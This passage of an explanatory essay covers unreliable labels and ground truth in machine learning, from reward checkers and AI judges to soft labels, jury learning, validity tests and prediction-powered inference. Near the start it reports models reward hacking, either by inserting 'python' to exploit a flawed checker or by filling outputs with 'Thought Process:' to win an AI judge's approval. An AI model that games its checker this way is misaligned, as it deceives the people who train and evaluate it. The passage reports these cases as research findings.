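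An error that the model can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. Researchers altered one checker so that it wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. AI judges have similar weaknesses without being altered. One tended to approve answers that opened with reasoning-like phrases, and after training against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Unlike a photograph with a fixed wrong label, a model in this kind of training keeps trying new answers and repeats whatever earns a reward, so exploiting a rare error in the checker can become its usual behaviour.

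Adding more AI judges protects against errors less than one might expect, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof checker can't establish that a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, two positive cubes never add up to another cube. If someone writing this theorem in Lean forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a model will seem weak at mathematics for failing to prove it. If they instead limit the statement to whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1, it is true only because no such numbers exist, and Lean will accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about cubes.

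Such slips are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi audited five benchmarks of formal mathematics and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them. A mathematician still has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### When random rewards raise scores

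In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they used rewards for correct answers. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, even rewards for wrong answers improved the score. Models from other families gained little or got worse.

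Random rewards can't tell a model which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something it already had. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Memory.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside the model and also found signs of memorization on MATH-500. On a benchmark without this problem, the gains were slight, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to present its answers properly.
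- **Habit.** The training method limits how far each update can change the model, a step called clipping. Shao and colleagues suggested that this favours what the model already tends to do, which in this case was to reason by writing code, a habit that often led it to the right answer.
- **Strength.** Other researchers calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. They attributed them to the model's general strength and found gains outside the Qwen family too.

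*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader account, in which random rewards can bring out an ability if the model already has it and the request is enough to prompt it. In its experiments, training a model on meaningless strings of text gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

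The evidence for memorization on MATH-500 is strong, but memorization may not explain every gain, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. A rising score doesn't prove that the rewards were accurate, because this model's score rose without any accurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a second copy of the model on random rewards for comparison, and testing both copies on problems published after the model was made.

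### Grading rubrics for medicine and law

Few questions in medicine or law have an answer that a program can look up. Developers have tried to create checkable rewards for these fields by writing rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and two for asking how long the pain has lasted. One for a contract might give points for noticing that only one side can cancel. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the points add up to the reward.

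This replaces one vague question with several narrower ones, which should be easier to agree on. But experts often disagree when they grade open-ended answers. Two of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used give an idea of how much:

| What the experts graded | Pairs of experts who agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Models' emotional support for young LGBT people | 69% | 0.53 |
| Which of two conversations with a model was better | 66% | 0.49 |

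This is better than the 0.38 among the Glasgow consultants who graded intensive-care records, but far from the near-certainty of a mathematics answer key. Agreement on a doctor's or lawyer's rubric could be higher, because some items, such as "mentions an ambulance", leave little room for opinion, though others, such as "explains the risks clearly", leave much more.

AI judges add errors of their own. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical rubric items and wrongly rejected 6.8%. They compared the judge with a panel of leading AI models, so these figures leave out any mistakes that the panel shared with the judge. On the harder half of a set of disputed items, 18 judges were 56% to 85% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

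Training makes a weak judge less reliable because the model learns what the judge will accept. Among the items that a weak medical judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. That share did not grow under a strong judge, so better judges solve part of the problem.

A strong judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. An answer about chest pain could earn every point and still bury the advice to call an ambulance under a page of other information. After the model was trained with the strong judge, other judges compared its new answers with its earlier ones without using the rubric, and preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% of the requests.

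## What can be done when there is no sure ground truth?

Developers need to find out what is wrong with their labels before they pay to fix them, because a fix for one problem may not solve another. Adding annotators won't improve a bad proxy, for example, and choosing a better proxy won't recover outcomes that nobody recorded. Similarly, a better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric.

### Finding the fault

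Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, offer a scheme for doing this. They reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed 10 researchers who had labelled data, nine of whom had also managed labelling projects.

The interviews covered decisions that published papers rarely mention. One team, labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, had to choose between labelling each sentence and labelling each whole exchange. It chose whole exchanges because this raised agreement, which made the labels more reliable. But the choice also made them less valid, because if a lawyer made the same sexual remark about a woman five times in one exchange, the team now counted it once, although hearing it five times probably affects a jury more.

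Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of trouble, which can all look like disagreement or wrong labels in the finished data.

| Source | What is wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain the annotator, give feedback or remove the annotator's labels |
| Ambiguity | The instructions leave the answer open | Rewrite the instructions or the categories |
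| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Process the data differently or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | Rewrite the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the label | Remove that annotator's labels |

If a photograph of a mole is too blurred to judge, retraining the dermatologist won't help. If a survey of human preferences contains answers written by an AI, those answers are a problem even if many people would have given the same ones. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them. If the instructions were ambiguous, new annotators would have disagreed just as much.

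Two cheap checks help to distinguish the sources of disagreement between annotators. Developers can add a "cannot tell" option, which annotators will use for items that are impossible to label. They can also give annotators the same items again weeks later. Annotators who change their answers were probably careless or guessing, while those who repeat them have a settled view. Harvey and colleagues suggest that this second check separates ambiguity from subjectivity, but it won't always do so, because an annotator may consistently apply one reading of a vague instruction. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language technology research reported using this check.

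Validity needs checks like those that Jacobs and Wallach proposed. Harvey and colleagues describe how these work in practice:

- **Do the labels look right?** Almost all the interviewees read through a sample of labels, but they didn't publish what they found.
- **Do the categories cover the concept?** One interviewee asked people who knew the underlying theory to rate each category for clarity and fit.
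- **Do the labels match other labels for the same concept?** This is often impossible to check. In a review of datasets about negation, a third had no written guidelines to compare.
- **Do the labels predict what they should?** Annotators in one project labelled people's emotions from moment to moment, but the developers judged the labels by whether they could predict if someone was generally sad, which is a different thing.
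- **Do the labels reveal something they shouldn't?** In some widely used language datasets, a model could work out which annotator had written an example, so the data had recorded the annotators' habits too.

The study doesn't measure how well any of these remedies work, and all the interviewees were researchers in North America. The advice on subjectivity also suits only some projects. Clearer instructions help developers who want everyone to apply one standard, but they hide the differences of opinion that other developers want to learn about.

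### Keeping the disagreement

A developer who wants to keep those differences can train on the spread of labels. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the dataset stores 0.6, known as a soft label, instead of "toxic". If *p* is the model's predicted probability of "toxic", the usual training loss is then

loss = −0.6 × ln(*p*) − 0.4 × ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 0.6. When *p* is 0.9, the loss is 0.98. With the single label "toxic", the loss would keep falling as *p* rose towards 1, so training would push the model towards certainty about a comment that people disagree about.

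Soft labels cost nothing extra if the developer has already paid for several votes per item. They are rough, though, because the share of five annotators who choose a label can easily be 20 percentage points away from the share of all users who would choose it. They also include annotators' mistakes and don't show who disagreed.

Developers can find out who disagreed by training a model to predict each annotator's label separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, Learning with Disagreements, in which 15 teams tried one or both approaches on four datasets. The table shows how well the best system predicted individual annotators' answers, compared with always giving the most common answer. For the two datasets with rating scales, the error is the average distance between the prediction and the annotator's answer, as a share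 of the scale.

| What annotators judged | Number of annotators | Error of the best system | Error of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, in nine languages | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Whether one statement follows from another (VariErr) | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

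On irony, the best system barely improved on the simplest possible guess, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Results were much better on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item. Those people had also written a reason for each label, which few ordinary datasets include, and the three leading systems used these reasons.

Annotators' earlier labels were usually more useful than their demographic details. The winning team found that age, gender and similar details made almost no difference, although another team gained something from nationality and ethnicity. The three best teams produced their soft labels by predicting each annotator's answer and combining the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second-placed team did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's past labels.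 On irony, the winner's predicted shares were still off by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for the simple guess.

Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether these systems can predict the views of people they weren't trained on. A platform would need this ability for users who have never labelled anything.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

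Even if a platform could predict perfectly that 40% of users will find a comment toxic, it would still have to decide what percentage justifies removal. A forum for children might remove anything that at least 20% of users find toxic, while a forum for political debate might set the threshold at 70%.

Gordon and colleagues accept this objection and try to bring the choice into the open. In jury learning, the developer decides who should judge a comment:

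1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate any comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's other ratings and the annotator's background.
2. Fill 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example "four Black women, four conservatives and four people of any kind".
3. Draw 100 juries that fit the description, predict every juror's rating and average the ratings within each jury.
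4. Take the middle result of the 100 as the verdict, and report how many juries would have decided differently.

One option is to train a model to predict each annotator's rating instead of a single correct one. In a test on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), such a model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. The improvement was larger for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

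Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original dataset, and they reversed about 14% of the standard model's decisions. These reversals tended to involve comments on which the annotators had disagreed.

The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose nine jurors would give a comment 0.8 on average, the other three would give it 1.5, and the platform removes anything that scores at least 1:

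nine and three: (9 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.975, so the comment stays

eight and four: (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 ≈ 1.03, so the comment goes

A platform that knows one seat would change the outcome might send the comment to a human moderator.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, since there was no independent right answer to compare them with. A developer could fill a jury with bigots. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people can object to it. They warn that platforms might blame the "jury" for unpopular decisions, and that the method requires sensitive facts about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, which could leak. Unlike real jurors, the simulated jurors never discuss a comment or change their minds.

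Jury learning suits questions about standards better than questions about facts. If dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a hospital convenes a panel to find the right answer, not to represent different kinds of dermatologist.

### Testing a doubtful proxy

If a label is a poor proxy, choosing different annotators won't help, because they will all be judging the wrong thing. Developers usually can't compare a model's predictions with the construct the label stands for, but they can check whether the model predicts something it shouldn't. For example, a law school that wants to admit students who will do well can check whether its model mainly identifies white applicants.

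Amanda Coston turns this idea into a statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture things it isn't meant to capture. The test has four steps:

1. Choose one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and one forbidden outcome, such as race.
2. On one part of the data, convert the model's scores into the best probabilities they can provide for each outcome.
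3. On another part, measure how far those probabilities are from the truth for each person.
4. Check whether the errors for the forbidden outcome are reliably larger than those for the acceptable ones. If they are, the model passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of people, race was the best predicted of the four outcomes compared. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, did not pass either.

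The test also gave inconclusive results for COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The acceptable outcome was rearrest within two years, and the forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

The race result for the law school is weaker than it looks. In these data 93% of people are white, while about half have above-median grades. If a useless model gives everyone the same score, the best probabilities it can provide are a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For every white person, the guess about race is closer to the truth than the guess about grades, so the model would seem to predict race better than grades for 93% of people.

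Step 2 is meant to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but does not fully do so. The result for COMPAS and age has the same weakness, because relatively few defendants were under 25. A fairer test would measure how much the model improves on a guess based only on how common each outcome is.

The evidence against the first law school model is better. Its ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. But the failure of the model trained to hide race may be weak evidence about that model.

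Even if COMPAS passed by predicting rearrest much better than age does, rearrest would still be a poor record of crime. If a model fails, adjusting it until it happens to pass would defeat the purpose of the test. Coston recommends that developers collect more test data and then rethink the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with illness.

### Letting chance reveal missing outcomes

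Some outcomes are missing because of an earlier decision, and the most direct way to recover them is to make a few of those decisions at random. In the bail case, a judge released 100 of 200 similar defendants, of whom 20 reoffended. To find out about the other 100, the court could release 20 of them by lottery. Suppose 12 reoffend. Each person released by lottery stands for five of the 100, so

estimated reoffenders if all were released = 20 + 12 / 0.20 = 80 out of 200

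The court's ordinary records suggested a rate of 20%, but the estimate from the lottery is about 40%. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 releases, the true rate among the held defendants could plausibly be from 40% to 80%. The draw has to be random, because if a judge picked the 20 who seemed safest, the new records would be misleading in the same way as the old ones.

The lottery clearly raises an ethical problem, because twelve of the people it released committed crimes that jail would have prevented, and their victims never agreed to take part. But it also freed eight people who would otherwise have been jailed, and without it nobody would have known that they were no danger.

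Random audits have a similar drawback. Suppose a city like Amsterdam investigated 500 welfare applicants at random and found errors in 40 applications. It could estimate the true error rate at about 8%, give or take 2.4 points, but it would also have demanded bank records from 460 people who had done nothing wrong.

The remedy is easiest to justify when a wrong decision has minor consequences and can be undone. A hospital that offers a blood test to a random sample of patients does little harm. A bank that lends to some applicants it would normally reject mostly risks its own money, although a borrower who can't repay also suffers.

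An organization can reduce the harm by deciding at random only in close cases, or by checking documents instead of visiting homes. But a court that decides at random only in close cases learns nothing about the defendants it considers most dangerous. Comparing strict and lenient judges can also reveal some of the missing outcomes without releasing anyone just to collect data.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few good ones

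Sometimes a developer can get only a few trustworthy labels, but thousands of labels from a model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical method for combining the two. The method uses the trusted labels to measure the model's average error, and subtracts that error from the estimate based on the model's labels.

Suppose a platform wants to know what share of its comments break a rule. A careful panel and an AI judge both label 200 randomly chosen comments.

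| | Panel: breaks the rule | Panel: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: breaks the rule | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Judge: does not | 2 | 144 | 146 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The judge flags 27% of these comments and the panel 22%, so the judge's figure is 5 points too high. The judge then labels another 10,000 comments and flags 26% of them:

corrected share = 26% − (27% − 22%) = 21%

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
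|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 labels alone | 26% | ±0.9 points |
| Panel's 200 labels alone | 22% | ±5.7 points |
| Both combined | 21% | ±3.7 points |

The judge's own figure is wrong, although it looks by far the most precise. The combined estimate is about as precise as one based on 480 panel labels, so the platform has saved the cost of 280 labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the method reduced the need for human labels by different amounts in different real datasets. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it. For a question about health insurance, the number of labels needed fell only from 6,653 to 5,569. In every application they tried, treating the machine's labels as true gave a range that missed the correct answer.

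How many panel labels the method saves depends on how closely the judge's labels correlate with the panel's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the share of the variation in trusted labels that the cheap labels account for. For the platform, *R*² is about 0.67, so a well-tuned version of the method would need about a third as many panel labels.

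An LLM judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this in simulations comparing groups that did not really differ, where a sound test should report a difference 5% of the time. With ratings on a scale and no correction, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, in the "almost perfect" range. With yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time. This is probably because random error hides a noisy judge's bias, while a precise judge's bias looks like a real difference between the groups.

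Arawjo recommends at least 30 trusted labels for each group being compared, and never fewer than 15. Developers must choose the items at random and must not use them to improve the judge, since the judge would then look better on those items than on the rest. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

Researchers disagree about whether the method can do worse than using the trusted labels alone. If the judge is poor, the original version can give a wider margin of error than those labels do. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that gives a poor judge less weight, and stated that it always improves on the trusted labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that in some practical settings this version does worse, and that its margins of error can be too narrow. The two results are compatible if the guarantee holds only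 for large samples, as Arawjo describes it. But people use the method because they have few trusted labels, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

The method also needs reliable labels in the trusted set. If the panel members all make the same mistake, the correction moves the estimate towards it. The method corrects only totals and averages, so the platform learns that about 21% of its comments break the rule, but not which of the judge's 2,600 flags were wrong.

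### Reporting results under several ground truths

When no single set of labels can be trusted as ground truth, developers can build more than one, each using a different definition, and see whether their conclusions change. They choose the definitions before seeing any results, score the same predictions against each set and publish all the scores. If one moderation model scores higher than another under both a strict and a lenient reading of the rules, the platform can choose it without settling which reading is right. If the ranking reverses, the platform has to decide which reading it wants to enforce.

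The law school data show how much one number can hide. Coston scored the model that predicts first-year grades against three measures of success.

| Measure of success | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Overall law school grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |

A company selling this model could advertise 0.76 and a critic could reply that it is only 0.63, and both would be telling the truth. A buyer needs to see all three figures and to know whether the school cares more about grades or about producing qualified lawyers.

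This costs little when the outcomes are already on record, but labelling everything under two sets of rules can double the cost. It also can't reveal a fault that every version shares. All three law school measures, for example, leave out the applicants whom no school admitted.

### Deciding without a model

An organization can also decide not to automate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats a prediction tool as one option among several, alongside leaving decisions to staff or following a written rule about who comes first. Housing authorities often use such rules to hand out rent vouchers. Their priority lists reflect different aims, including helping people in poor health, favouring local residents and rewarding people officials consider deserving.

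A housing rule that puts families with young children first doesn't predict anything, so it needs no labels. People can read it and argue about whether it is fair. A model that ranked the same families by "housing need" would require a recorded outcome to stand in for need, and the choice of outcome would be harder for the public to see.

A prediction tool takes money and staff time that could be spent on something else, and a programme with room for everyone eligible wouldn't need to rank people.

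But rejecting a model leaves some other way of making the decision in place, as it did in Amsterdam. In 2020 California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Advocacy groups had warned that the assessments could be inaccurate and biased. The vote kept cash bail, which can treat two equally dangerous defendants differently because only one can afford to pay.
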